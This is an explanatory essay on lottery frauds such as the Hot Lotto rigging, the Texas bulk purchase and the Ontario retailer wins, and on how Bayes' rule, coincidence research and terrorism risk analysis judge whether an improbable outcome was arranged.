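The win itself did not arouse suspicion. Nobody claimed the $16.5 million jackpot for almost a year. Then a man in Quebec phoned the Iowa Lottery and read out the ticket's correct 15-digit code, but couldn't answer questions the real buyer should have been able to. In a later call, he said the ticket belonged to someone who wanted to stay anonymous. On 29 December 2011, less than two hours before the deadline, a law firm presented the ticket on behalf of a trust in Belize. Iowa does not allow anonymous claims, and the trust's lawyer gave up the money rather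 than name its owners.

Even then, the inquiry nearly failed, and Forgrave writes in *The man who cracked the lottery* that the file was barely half an inch thick when it reached the prosecutor Rob Sand in July 2014, after more than two years. Investigators released shop video of the man who had bought the ticket, and according to Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught*, lottery employees in Maine and Iowa recognised Tipton's voice.

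At Tipton's trial in 2015, prosecutors suggested that he had installed self-deleting malware from a USB stick while visiting the draw room in November 2010. The jury convicted him, although investigators did not yet know how he had rigged the draw. They later examined the computer from the 2007 Wisconsin draw and found the date code, and in 2017 Tipton admitted that he had put such code in place in 2005 or 2006.

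The Iowa Supreme Court threw out Tipton's conviction in June 2017 because the state had brought the charges too late (Laird, 2017, *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement*). By then he was about to plead guilty to other charges. A judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison. In January 2020 he sued Iowa, saying that he had pleaded guilty under pressure to crimes he did not commit. He left prison on parole in 2022.

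### Buying nearly every combination in Texas

A Lotto Texas player picks six numbers from 54. *Former Texas Lottery chief heads to court* (Vasquez, 2026) puts the number of combinations at 25,827,165 and the group's spending at about $26 million. The draw of 22 April 2023 produced 3, 5, 18, 29, 30 and 52. Nobody had arranged this result, which had a 1 in 25.8 million chance before the draw. The group made its own win likely by holding a ticket for almost every combination.

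The purchase made sense only because the jackpot had grown over 93 drawings, from $5 million in September 2022 to an advertised $95 million. The advertised figure assumes payment over 30 years. The immediate cash value was $57.8 million, according to the Texas Lottery Commission's *$95 Million Lotto Texas Jackpot-Winning Ticket Sold in Colleyville* (2023). At the same ratio of cash to advertised prize, and ignoring the smaller prizes, buying every combination would lose money before tax if the advertised jackpot were below about $42 million.

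We can estimate from the smaller prizes what share of the possible combinations the group had bought. For any winning combination, 288 others match five of its six numbers. A buyer who holds a tenth of all combinations should therefore hold about a tenth of those 288. Ravitch (2024) quotes a Houston Chronicle analysis of the state's prize records, which found that a company called Rook TX had cashed 289 tickets, one for the jackpot and one for each of the 288. If the group had left out 1 per cent of the combinations at random, it would have had only about a 6 per cent chance of holding all 288, so it had probably bought more than 99 per cent of the combinations.

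The same records show what look like two smaller attempts. Rook TX claimed 55 second prizes from the 15 April draw, which suggests it had bought about 19 per cent of the combinations and had the same chance at the jackpot. On 1 April, a claimant whom the newspaper could not trace had won 17 second prizes with tickets from the same two shops, which suggests about 6 per cent of the combinations. Neither attempt won the jackpot. The group bought nearly every combination a week after the 15 April draw.

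Printing the tickets was harder than paying for them, because the group had about 72 hours between draws and had to print an average of 100 combinations a second. The state agency helped, according to the Houston Chronicle's *How the Texas Lottery Commission helped rich investors win*. One company, Lottery.com, had sold no tickets for months. On the morning that buying began, it wrote to the agency that it was ready to resume sales, and the agency reactivated its licence seven minutes later. Lottery.com asked for ten extra ticket terminals that day, an affiliated shop asked for five, and another firm got a dozen. The Headliners Foundation's *Gaming the Texas Lottery*, an account of the newspaper's investigation, adds that the operators fed the terminals from devices loaded with millions of combinations, although the rules forbade connecting any device to them.

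The main remaining risk was that other players would also pick the winning combination. They had bought a little over 2 million tickets, so if they chose their numbers at random, there was about an 8 per cent chance that at least one of them would match it. Half the cash prize would still have slightly exceeded the cost of the tickets, before tax. A three-way split would have meant a loss, but the chance of that was only about 1 in 300. The risk would have been far greater if a rival group had done the same. The group had the only winning ticket, and the Headliners Foundation puts its profit at about $20 million.

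Three days after the draw, the agency's director, Gary Grief, announced that groups buying tickets in bulk had probably bought the winning ticket and that nothing prohibited this. The buyers' identities took longer to emerge because Texas lets large winners stay anonymous. Texas Standard, a radio programme, later interviewed a Wall Street Journal reporter who named the Australian gambler Zeljko Ranogajec as the financier and Bernard Marantelli as the man who ran the operation.

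Legislators reacted two years after the draw, in 2025, by abolishing the lottery commission and giving its duties to another agency. In April 2026 a grand jury indicted the former commission and Grief for abuse of official capacity, according to the Travis County District Attorney's Office (2026), which alleges that they misused government resources. Runnels (2026) reports that a prosecutor had dismissed an identical indictment against Grief earlier that month. Grief's lawyer denies any crime and calls the case political. FOX 7 Austin's *Former Texas Lottery Commission, director face new indictments in Travis County* gave 16 October 2026 as the date of the next hearing. The charges concern the officials' conduct, not the buyers'.

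Later winners in Texas and Iowa sued, claiming they would have won more without the interventions. Jerry Reed won $7.5 million in Texas a month after the big purchase, and argues that his jackpot would have been far larger if Rook TX had not emptied it. Rook TX's *Notice of Removal to Business Court* (2025) responds that he was unhappy with a windfall and wanted more. Larry Dawson, who won $6 million in Hot Lotto a few months after the rigged draw, sued for another $10 million on similar grounds and settled for $1.5 million. The head of the Iowa Lottery objected that no one could know what would have happened. He had a point, since a bigger jackpot attracts more players, and one of them might have won it first.

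### What the schemes needed

| | Pennsylvania, 1980 | Hot Lotto, 2010 | Texas, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had to happen | One of eight numbers comes up | One of two combinations comes up | Almost any combination comes up |
| Chance without the scheme | 1 in 125 | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 25.8 million for a single ticket |
| Chance with it | Close to 1, if the weights worked | Close to 1, on the court's account | More than 99 per cent |
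| Access | The balls, twice in one evening | The draw software | Dozens of ticket terminals for three days |
| Money | Enough for large bets on eight numbers | The price of a few tickets | About $26 million |
| Left to chance | Whether the betting looked odd | Whether anyone could collect safely | Whether another player shared the prize |

Money and access to the draw could substitute for each other. Tipton controlled the software and needed almost no money, while the Texas group had no influence over the draw and needed $26 million. Perry had only partial access and made up for it with accomplices, any of whom could expose the scheme. Prosecutors charged seven men in Pennsylvania. If each member of such a group has an independent 10 per cent chance of revealing the secret, there is only a 48 per cent chance that all seven keep it. The Maragos brothers testified against Perry, and Robert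 Rhodes agreed to testify against his friend Tipton.

In Pennsylvania and Iowa, the conspirators found it easier to rig the draw than to collect the prize without attracting attention. Tipton's associates collected prizes in Colorado, Wisconsin, Kansas and Oklahoma, usually by having a friend or a company make the claim, but he failed to collect the largest jackpot. In all these cases, an estimate of s would be close to one for "the chosen numbers come up" but much lower for "the agent gets the money and keeps it".

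Lotteries responded mostly by guarding against the method that had just worked. Pennsylvania moved its draw to another city, appointed a security chief and checked staff backgrounds, none of which would have stopped a trusted programmer. After Tipton's arrest, the Multi-State Lottery Association brought in new equipment and software and divided duties among more people. These changes would not have hindered a group that only bought tickets.

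Texas has since made buying on that scale very difficult. Each terminal may now print no more than 5,000 tickets a day, so buying every combination in three days would take about 1,700 terminals. It would also take more than 258,000 separate purchases, because the law limits a buyer to 100 tickets per transaction, according to the Texas Legislature's note on the bill. Two bills filed for the 2027 session would go further, one by abolishing the lottery and the other by limiting it to games without drawings (Ardary, 2026, *Texas bills would end the lottery or ban drawing games*).

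Virginia adopted a similar safeguard decades earlier, after a group tried in 1992 to buy every combination in a draw, which would have cost about $7 million. The state began granting extra terminals only to shops whose past sales justified them. According to the Houston Chronicle, this rule would have blocked the Texas operation, but Texas had not adopted it.

### What the record leaves out

Dividing the number of known frauds by the number of draws gives the rate of detected fraud, which can be lower than r, the probability that an agent intervenes. Suppose investigators have exposed 10 rigged draws in a million. If they catch every fraud, r is 1 in 100,000. If they catch one in a hundred, r is 1 in 1,000. Donna, the wife of the lottery president in the opening example, would have a 1 in 108,000 chance of winning in the first case and a 1 in 1,100 chance in the second. An observer cannot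 determine which is right from the exposed cases alone.

Tipton's history gives some reason to think that only a small share of frauds may come to light. The Colorado and Wisconsin lotteries paid his associates in 2005 and 2007, and for years both wins passed for luck. Investigators went back to them only because of the unclaimed Hot Lotto ticket. If Tipton had thrown that ticket away, or found someone willing to claim it openly, the earlier wins might still be considered honest. Purchases like the one in Texas are also hard to count because, according to the Houston Chronicle, nobody tracks how often groups of investors target a lottery.

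Failed attempts are also missing from the known cases. If Perry's weights had not worked and the machines had produced 271, his partners would have lost their bets and nobody would have had reason to investigate. The known cases therefore make s look higher than it is. The smaller Texas purchases are an exception, but they drew attention only after the large one had succeeded.

A random audit could give a better estimate of r than the list of scandals. If inspectors chose n past draws at random, examined each one thoroughly and found no fraud, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that r was below about 3/n. To rule out the value of 1 in 10,000 used in the Donna example, they would need about 30,000 clean draws. They would need more if a few people committed most of the frauds, as Tipton committed at least five, because draws that share a dishonest programmer are not independent. The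 inspectors would also have to read the software, because Tipton's generator would have passed a test run on an ordinary evening.

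## When is a rare outcome evidence that someone arranged it?

Inspectors who read a lottery's software may find direct evidence of fraud, but most people who suspect a draw was rigged have only the result and some idea of who wanted it. They need Bayes' rule to work out how strongly this evidence supports their suspicion, and the rule is simplest to apply with odds.

### Bayes' rule and Donna's win

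Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses. If rigging is three times as probable as a fair draw, the odds of rigging are 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. For a result E, Bayes' rule is

P(rigged | E) / P(fair | E) = [P(E | rigged) / P(E | fair)] × [P(rigged) / P(fair)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, the odds of rigging before anyone knows the result. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the result is in a rigged draw than in a fair one. Their product is the posterior odds, the odds of rigging given the result.

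With the values used earlier for the Georgia lottery, John successfully rigs 9 draws in 100,000, so the prior odds of rigging are about 1 to 11,000. Donna wins all the draws he rigs and 3 in 10 million of the fair ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 million. The posterior odds that John arranged her win are therefore about 300 to 1.

The likelihood ratio here is simply a/p, so it depends on who wins. In the table, every winner holds three tickets.

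| Winner | a | Likelihood ratio | Odds of rigging after the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donna, if John would cheat only for her | 1 | 3.3 million | 300 to 1 |
| One of ten people John might equally favour | 0.1 | 330,000 | 30 to 1 |
| Someone John is no likelier to favour than chance is | 3 in 10 million | 1 | 1 to 11,000 |
| Someone John would never help | 0 | 0 | None |

All four winners had the same tiny chance in a fair draw. If an observer has no idea whether John would favour the winner, their suspicion that he rigged the draw stays at its prior, however small p is. Likewise, Tipton's Hot Lotto ticket aroused no suspicion because nobody knew whose it was.

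On these figures, the probability that the draw was fair, given that Donna won, is 1 in 301, not the 3 in 10 million chance she had of winning a fair draw. It depends on the prior probability of rigging as much as on the ticket count. If only one organiser in 10 million would try to cheat for his wife, then given her win, the odds that the draw was rigged are 0.3 to 1, and it was probably honest.

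### Why improbability is not enough

*Causes, Coincidences, and Theories* (Griffiths, 2004) quotes a passage in which Laplace considers letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". He argues that we suspect someone arranged them because they form a word, even though this order is no less possible than any other. If no language used the word, the same sequence would look like any other jumble.

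If 26 letters are equally likely in each place, every string of 14 letters has a probability of about 1 in 6.5 × 10^19. Suppose that one in a million people who lay out 14 letters would spell "Constantinople". The likelihood ratio of arrangement to chance is then about 65 trillion, enough to overcome almost any prior. If a person is only as likely to choose a meaningless string as chance is to produce it, the ratio is one.

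Philosophers have since tried to define what, besides low probability, makes an event surprising. According to Griffiths, George Schlesinger proposed in 1991 that an event is surprising when its *kind* is rare. Suppose you meet four people at a party and all were born on 3 August. The probability of those four dates is 1 in 17.7 billion, the same as for any other four dates in a given order. But the probability that all four share a birthday, whatever the date, is only 1 in 48.6 million, whereas four people have four different birthdays 98 per cent of the time.

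Griffiths objects that an event belongs to many kinds at once. Four birthdays on 3 August are also four birthdays in August and four birthdays between June and November, so Schlesinger's proposal needs a rule for choosing among these kinds. An event of a rare kind can also seem unremarkable. Getting 15 heads in 23 tosses is less likely (5.84 per cent) than getting four heads in four tosses (6.25 per cent), yet only the four heads look odd.

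Paul Horwich had offered a different account in 1982, which Griffiths reached independently. On this view, a result is surprising when some other hypothesis makes it much more probable. The statistician I. J. Good, reviewing Horwich's book, added that the other hypothesis must not be entirely untenable. Horwich's account explains the coin tosses if we compare a fair coin with one whose bias is equally likely to take any value. With the second coin, every possible number of heads has the same probability, which is 1/5 for four tosses and 1/24 for 23. The likelihood ratio in favour of bias is therefore 3.2 for four heads in four tosses but only 0.7 for 15 heads in 23, which slightly favours a fair coin.

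Good's condition depends on the prior. Griffiths imagines that a chemical might affect the sex of rats, and that the first eight rats born after its use are male. He also imagines a friend who claims to move coins by thought and gets eight heads in a row. By the same formula, the likelihood ratio is 28 in both cases. If the prior odds for the chemical are 1 to 10, the posterior odds are almost 3 to 1 that it works. If the prior odds for the friend's powers are 1 to a million, they rise only to about 1 to 35,000. Most people would call the rats evidence and the coins a coincidence. Griffiths defines a coincidence as an event that supports a hypothesis, but not enough for us to accept it. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* later took a similar view, treating a sense of coincidence as a sign that some unknown cause may be at work.

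### Describing the event independently of the result

An observer who already knows the result can nearly always find someone who might have wanted it. If a stranger wins John's lottery, a reporter may discover that she went to school with his cousin. It is then tempting to raise the value of *a* for her, even though any winner would look suspicious with enough digging.

Gurevich and Passmore start from an old principle, usually credited to Antoine Cournot, that an event of very small probability will not happen. The principle is false as stated, because every lottery has a winner, but it becomes reasonable if one specifies the event before a single trial. Nobody is surprised if Grant draws the king of spades from a deck, but we suspect a trick if he announces the card first. Gurevich and Passmore point out that the announcement need not come first. If Yuri names the king of spades afterwards,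 without having learned anything about which card Grant drew, the match is just as suspicious, because his description is still independent of the result.

They also allow some descriptions by people who know the result. Suppose a coin lands heads 40 times and then tails once. With a fair coin, this sequence has the same 1 in 2.2 trillion chance as any other sequence of 41 flips, but "all heads except the last" is so short that someone could easily have written it down beforehand. Describing a typical sequence takes about as long as listing every flip.

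A description's length depends on the vocabulary, so Gurevich and Passmore fix the vocabulary to suit the case. For the lottery, it has terms for little more than the players, John, and who is close to him. They then count the symbols in the shortest logical formula that picks out the suspicious event, in this case that the winner belongs to John's circle. The vocabulary must be small, because if it included every player's name, every possible winner would have a short description and the test would be useless.

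The event should also be broader than what happened. In another of their examples, seven of 50 prospective jurors belong to a Facebook group of about 100 people that discusses the case, although officials supposedly chose the jurors at random from a million people. Gurevich and Passmore calculate the probability that at least two jurors belong to the group, rather than exactly seven. Even this broader event has a probability of only about 1 in 80,000, and it is harder to accuse the investigator of tailoring it.

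Sometimes an investigator can set up a test in which the probability of a coincidence is known. Alice thinks her former boyfriend Chris is following her to restaurants, but the two once lived together and may simply like the same places. So she and her partner pick a restaurant at random each night from a list of 100, and Chris turns up on five nights out of ten. Shared tastes can't explain these meetings, because the restaurants were chosen at random. If Chris visits one restaurant a night without knowing their choice, the probability of five or more meetings in ten nights is about 1 in 41 million.

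Gurevich and Passmore concede that their method leaves an "annoying freedom" in choosing the vocabulary, the event and the probability threshold. They think only experience and accumulated records can reduce it. A short description is also an imperfect substitute for knowing what an agent wants. For example, the multiples of nine in the Philippine lottery have a very short description, but a sensible cheat would have avoided them.

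### The clerk whose party almost always won the draw

Gurevich and Passmore's cases include the real one of Nicholas Caputo, the Democratic clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, whose office drew lots to decide which party got the top line on the ballot. The Democrats got it 40 times out of 41. There is one way for them to win all 41 draws and there are 41 ways to lose exactly one, so if both parties have an even chance in each draw, the probability of 40 or more Democratic wins is 42/2^41, or about 1 in 52 billion.

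At the draw in August 1984, Caputo stood behind a glass partition, put slips of paper with the parties' names into small capsules, shook them in a box and took out the Democrats' capsule first. Republicans who had watched him sued the county. The trial judge found no evidence of fraud and let the draw stand, according to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985). The higher court agreed that it was too late to change an election already held, but wrote that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance". It urged the clerk to use larger capsules, remove the barrier and let witnesses see each step up close. It did not order these safeguards, although Justice Robert Clifford wanted to make them compulsory.

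The defence preferred to count only the draws since 1968, excluding three years in which deputies had drawn the capsules. On that count, Caputo had drawn the Democrats first 14 times out of 14, which has a probability of 1 in 16,384 if the draws were fair. Suppose 1 clerk in 10,000 steers the draw towards his own party, and only 1 in 100 of those are brazen enough to win almost every time. The full record then gives odds of about 52,000 to 1 that someone was steering the draw, while the shorter one gives odds of about 60 to 1 against it.

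The deputies' draws can arguably be left out when the question is whether Caputo cheated, but not when it is whether the county's draws were fair. Clifford, noting that Caputo had not conducted every draw, blamed the system rather than Caputo. David Wildstein, one of the Republicans who sued, recalls in *The Man With The Golden Arm* (2022) that the Democrats also came first when Caputo later let his deputy draw. Wildstein suspected that Caputo had chilled one capsule or dented it with a fingernail, but never found out whether he had.

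The record is much stronger evidence against a fair draw than it is evidence that someone rigged it. If the Democrats' capsule always went into a badly shaken box last and stayed on top, the same party could keep winning the draw without anyone intending it. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and there may be others besides "fair" and "rigged".

### Rejecting chance without an alternative

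William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used Caputo's draws before Gurevich and Passmore did, as an example in his general method for inferring design from small probabilities. He also applied the method to the emergence of life, an application Gurevich and Passmore consider hopeless. One can list the possible outcomes of a ballot draw and calculate their chances. For the emergence of life, they ask what the trial is, when it began and ended, what else could have happened, and which probabilities one is meant to reject, and p cannot be calculated without those answers.

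Bayes' rule supports a different objection, which holds even when p is known. An argument for design has to show that a designer would be more likely than chance to produce the event, and a tiny p doesn't establish this. Suppose a man John hates wins John's lottery. Someone who rejects chance whenever p is tiny might conclude that John arranged it, although this result is even less probable if John rigged the lottery than if the draw was random.

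Gurevich and Passmore's method doesn't assign a probability to cheating either. They say they want only to cast doubt on the assumption of a fair draw. The method works reasonably well in their examples because the background information they use, such as the clerk's party or the organiser's marriage, already points to an outcome that some agent would favour.

The universe is a harder case. If some physical constants had been slightly different, life could not exist, and some people infer that a creator chose them. Fallacy Files classes this inference as the lottery fallacy, since the constants had to have some values. That is a good objection to anyone who relies on improbability alone, but a defender could reply that a creator would favour a universe with life, just as John favours Donna. The argument then needs values for a, p and the prior, and nobody can get them by counting tickets.

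### The shopkeepers of Ontario

In 2001 Bob Edmonds took two lottery tickets to a shop in Coboconk, Ontario, to have them checked. One had won $250,000. The clerk didn't tell him and later claimed the prize herself. The draw was fair, but she had changed who collected the money. Edmonds spent three and a half years getting the lottery corporation to pay him $200,000, on condition that he keep the case confidential. The Canadian broadcaster CBC began to wonder how many similar cases there were.

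The statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal was asked whether people who sold lottery tickets in Ontario were winning too often. *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal* (Rosenthal, 2014) reports that the province paid 5,713 prizes of at least $50,000 from 1999 to 2006, about 200 of them to retailers, including shop employees. To estimate how many prizes retailers would have won honestly, Rosenthal assumed that their share of prizes would match their share of spending on tickets. The lottery corporation said it had neither of the two numbers he needed for this estimate.

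For the number of sellers, Rosenthal used an upper limit of 60,000, which came from a lottery executive's testimony in court. For their spending, the CBC surveyed shops, and the answers suggested that sellers spent at most about 1.5 times as much on tickets as the average adult. Ontario had about 8.9 million adults, so the expected number of wins was

5,713 × 60,000 × 1.5 / 8,900,000 ≈ 57

When many tickets each have a tiny chance of winning, the number of wins closely follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number of wins is 57, the probability of 200 or more is less than 1 in 10^48. Rosenthal warns that this probability assumes the 57 is correct, a condition that some news reports omitted. So he repeated the calculation with the corporation's largest figures, 101,000 sellers who spent 1.9 times the average. The expected number of wins rose to 123, but the probability of 200 or more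 was still less than 1 in 7 billion.

Calculating how wrong the assumptions would have to be is more informative. Honest sellers would be expected to win 200 times only if 60,000 of them each spent more than five times as much as the average adult, or 101,000 of them each spent about three times as much. No survey found a ratio close to either, and a separate study in Atlantic Canada put it at 1.52. Rosenthal also assumed that sellers played the same mix of games as everyone else. The data undercounted sellers' wins, because the corporation recorded a retailer's win only if the winner admitted to working in a shop. A later audit found far more retailer wins than had been recorded.

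If honest luck accounted for 57 of the 200 wins, about 72 per cent of them were fraudulent; if it accounted for 123, about 39 per cent were. Either figure justifies an investigation, but convicting a particular shopkeeper took evidence about individual tickets. One shop owner, Hafiz Malik, confessed to cashing a $5.7 million ticket that belonged to four friends. Another owner's daughter collected $12.5 million but could not give details of where she had bought the ticket. After police charged her family, the corporation traced the prize to seven construction workers.

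Other provinces had similar patterns. In Nova Scotia, shop owners had won 22 of 448 large prizes, when Rosenthal would have expected about one. California tested its retailers directly, without needing to estimate how often honest ones would win. An undercover investigator brought fake winning tickets into shops. Most retailers were honest, but some said the tickets had lost and later tried to claim the prizes.

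### Many opportunities for a coincidence

Rosenthal counted every large prize in the province. Someone who starts from one striking win has to ask how many other events would have seemed equally striking. Diaconis and Mosteller (1989), in *Methods for Studying Coincidences*, give statistical methods for answering such questions. According to Singal (2004), in *Coincidences*, Diaconis and Mosteller point out that people remember notable events and forget ordinary ones, so coincidences seem to happen more often than they should. They also describe a "law of truly large numbers", by which even very rare things happen given enough opportunities.

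People easily undercount the opportunities for a coincidence. Among 23 people, the probability that two share a birthday is 51 per cent, which surprises most people because they think of the 22 others who might share their own birthday rather than the 253 possible pairs. Diaconis and Mosteller add that people are flexible about what counts as a match, so two birthdays a day apart, or on the same day of different months, may also seem remarkable.

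For example, when a man won a second large lottery prize in 2011, R-bloggers' *Another lottery coincidence* (2011) calculated the chance that any of about 3,640 earlier winners would win again in a given draw. If each bought one ticket, the chance was about 1 in 20,000, compared with about 1 in 73 million for a single named winner. Over the year's 104 draws, the chance that any of them would win again comes to about 0.5 per cent. (The post gives 2 per cent, which does not follow from its figures.) The man reportedly spent about 1,000 euros a month on tickets, enough for some 62 entries per draw. If every earlier winner played as heavily, the chance that one of them would win again within a year would be about 28 per cent.

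Whether a double lottery win suggests cheating depends on how the observer found it. Suppose a lottery has 10 million players who each buy one ticket, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody rigs two draws for the same friend. If an investigator picks two draws in advance, the chance that one player wins both by luck is 1 in 10 million. If the suspected rigging concerns those two draws, a double win gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 that someone arranged it. But 1,000 draws contain 499,500 pairs, so the chance that somebody wins twice by luck is about 5 per cent. If the rigger might have chosen any two of those draws, a double win is about 500 times more likely to be luck than fraud. Similarly, a well-timed market bet is weaker evidence of cheating if someone picked it out from thousands afterwards.

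Bulgaria's lottery drew 4, 15, 23, 24, 35 and 42 on 6 September 2009, and the same six numbers four days later. The sports minister ordered an investigation, which found no wrongdoing, according to IFLScience's *The Lottery Drew the Same 6 Numbers 4 Days Apart*. The chance that two particular draws match is 1 in 13,983,816. But Hand (2014) calculates in *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery* that after 4,404 draws, or less than 43 years at two draws a week, some pair is more likely than not to have matched.

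This explains a repeat of some earlier result better than a repeat in consecutive draws. At two draws a week for 52 years, the lottery would have had about a 65 per cent chance of the first, but only about a 1 in 2,600 chance of the second. Hand answers that there are many lotteries. If 200 of them had the same odds and history, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of a consecutive repeat in at least one. That makes the Bulgarian draw unusual but not astonishing. A cheat would also have had little reason to choose numbers that were bound to attract attention. Accidental reuse of the old result was a more plausible alternative to chance than cheating, and worth checking for.

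Some outcomes remain improbable even after counting the many chances they had to occur. If 3,000 American counties had each held 41 fair ballot draws, the probability that at least one county's draws would favour the same party 40 or more times would still be only about 1 in 9 million. Luck therefore does not explain the Essex County record, even with a generous allowance for clerks who were never sued.

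### How people judge coincidences

Random sequences contain longer runs than people expect, and these runs can look deliberate. According to *Randomness and Coincidences* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001), people who invent a random series of heads and tails switch between the two about 60 per cent of the time, whereas a fair coin switches only half the time.

Londoners made a mistake of this kind during the Second World War. Many believed that German flying bombs were falling in clusters and hitting poorer districts disproportionately. R. D. Clarke, who worked for an insurance company, later divided part of south London into small squares and counted the 537 bombs that fell in them. The numbers of squares with no bombs, one bomb, two bombs and so on matched the Poisson distribution expected if bombs fell at random. An agent was certainly launching the bombs, so r was 1, but Clarke found no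 sign that it was choosing among districts.

People are quite good at judging how strongly a pattern points to a hidden cause. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 93 Stanford undergraduates to judge how big a coincidence various sets of birthdays were, with 14 kinds of relationship between the dates. Their model scores each set by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the dates are under a process that favours some regularity, such as dates close together or in the same month, with how probable they are if picked at random. In experiments of this kind, people's judgments have followed the likelihood ratio closely. That suggests that people who draw wild conclusions from coincidences err less in reading the evidence than in judging how plausible strange causes are to begin with.

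An experiment in Griffiths's thesis shows the same sensitivity. Its 64 participants watched cartoon cans of an unstable explosive and learned that an explosion took time to set off the neighbouring can. They then saw two, three, four or six cans explode simultaneously, with 16 people in each group. Most of those who saw two cans thought the explosions were independent, while most of those who saw six inferred a hidden common cause. The proportion inferring a common cause correlated at 0.97 with the predictions of a Bayesian model, although the model had a parameter that could be adjusted to fit the data.

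*Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?* (Dieguez, Wagner-Egger and Gauvrit, 2015) tested whether people believe in conspiracies because they underestimate chance. It reports three studies, with 107 students, 123 students and 217 adults recruited online. In the first, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Coincidence or Conspiracy?*, participants rated 40 strings of 12 Xs and Os from "certainly random" to "certainly not random". They also answered questions about conspiracy theories, such as whether the Apollo 11 moon landing was fake. People who believed one conspiracy theory tended to believe others, but they were no more likely than anyone else to see design in the strings. The same was true in the other two studies, even when the alternative to chance was malicious human interference. Both believers and non-believers could tell orderly strings from disorderly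 ones.

Other research partly disagrees. *Intention Seekers* (Brotherton and French, 2015) proposed that people who readily see actions as intentional will find conspiracy theories more plausible. An account from their university, Goldsmiths, also titled *Intention seekers*, reports "a small but reliable trend" for participants who interpreted more sentences as describing something deliberate to endorse more conspiracy theories. A later paper, *Connecting the dots*, reports that seeing patterns where there are none predicts belief in conspiracies. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) notes that some studies link conspiracy belief to a tendency to attribute intentions to inanimate objects, but not to a general bias towards seeing intention.

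Some of these findings are compatible, because the tasks measure different things. Rating strings of letters tests whether people recognise what chance produces, which corresponds to p. Reading intention into an ambiguous action is closer to a high prior for agents, or r. Someone can correctly judge that a string of letters is random and still suspect, before hearing any evidence, that powerful people arrange most of what happens.

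## Why do risk analysts treat attackers differently from accidents?

Someone who assesses the safety of a power station has to estimate how likely its pumps are to break down and how likely somebody is to sabotage them. Engineers have had good methods for estimating breakdowns for half a century, but analysts disagree about how well those methods work for sabotage.

### Multiplying the probabilities

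Probabilistic risk assessment estimates risk by multiplying the probabilities of successive events by their consequences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which combined two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

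Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of overheating is 1 in 10,000 a year. But a saboteur who knows the design will try to break both pumps, because breaking one achieves nothing. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody tries this, and half of such attempts succeed, the chance of overheating from sabotage is 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the chance from accidents. The second pump therefore protects the reactor much less against a saboteur who knows about it than against accidental failures.

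After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security took up probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. The usual formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack on a given target, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. In the notation of the lottery example, threat is r·a and vulnerability is s. If a target has a 1 in 100 chance of being attacked each year, and an attack has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and would probably kill 1,000 people if it did, the expected loss is three lives a year.

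Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued that a government with a limited budget and a vast number of possible precautions needs a common scale for comparing them, and that expected harm provides one. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns a flood, a faulty valve or a bomb, so terrorism needs no special kind of probability. They acknowledged that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggested game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, as an additional tool.

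The formula is hard to fault, since an expected loss is a probability multiplied by a loss. The dispute is about whether an analyst can estimate the threat without working out how the attacker decides, and whether the estimate will still hold after the defender acts on it.

### Estimates that attackers can use

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give two examples in which an estimate changes the probability it is supposed to measure. In both, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. In the first, the attacker avoids the top two because he expects the defender to be ready for them, and the bottom two because he considers them too hard. He chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely never happen. In the second, the attacker doesn't know which attack would work,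 so he tries the one the experts think is most likely to succeed. Their prediction then comes true, as it would have even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

Attackers can change their plans in response to risk estimates, whereas earthquakes don't respond to hazard maps. Forecasts can also influence human behaviour outside security. An agency could prevent attackers from using its estimates by keeping them secret, so Brown and Cox add an example in which the attacker never sees the defender's analysis but can do his own research.

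An attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides believe at the start that attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

Judged on these figures alone, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should put everything into guarding B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that he learns it would, and then he carries it out. Otherwise he switches to A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Guarding only B saves an expected

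0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

while splitting the defence saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

The defender's original probabilities were accurate. Her mistake was to assume that the attacker would still be relying on them when he chose.

The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out. In the last column of the table, an attacker who learns that both attacks would work chooses A, as Brown and Cox assume.

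| Defence | Lives saved if he can't investigate | Lives saved if he can test B | Lives saved if he can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A heavily | 0 | 108,000 | 270,000 |
| Guard B heavily | 540,000 | 540,000 | 378,000 |
| Guard both lightly | 480,000 | 576,000 | 576,000 |

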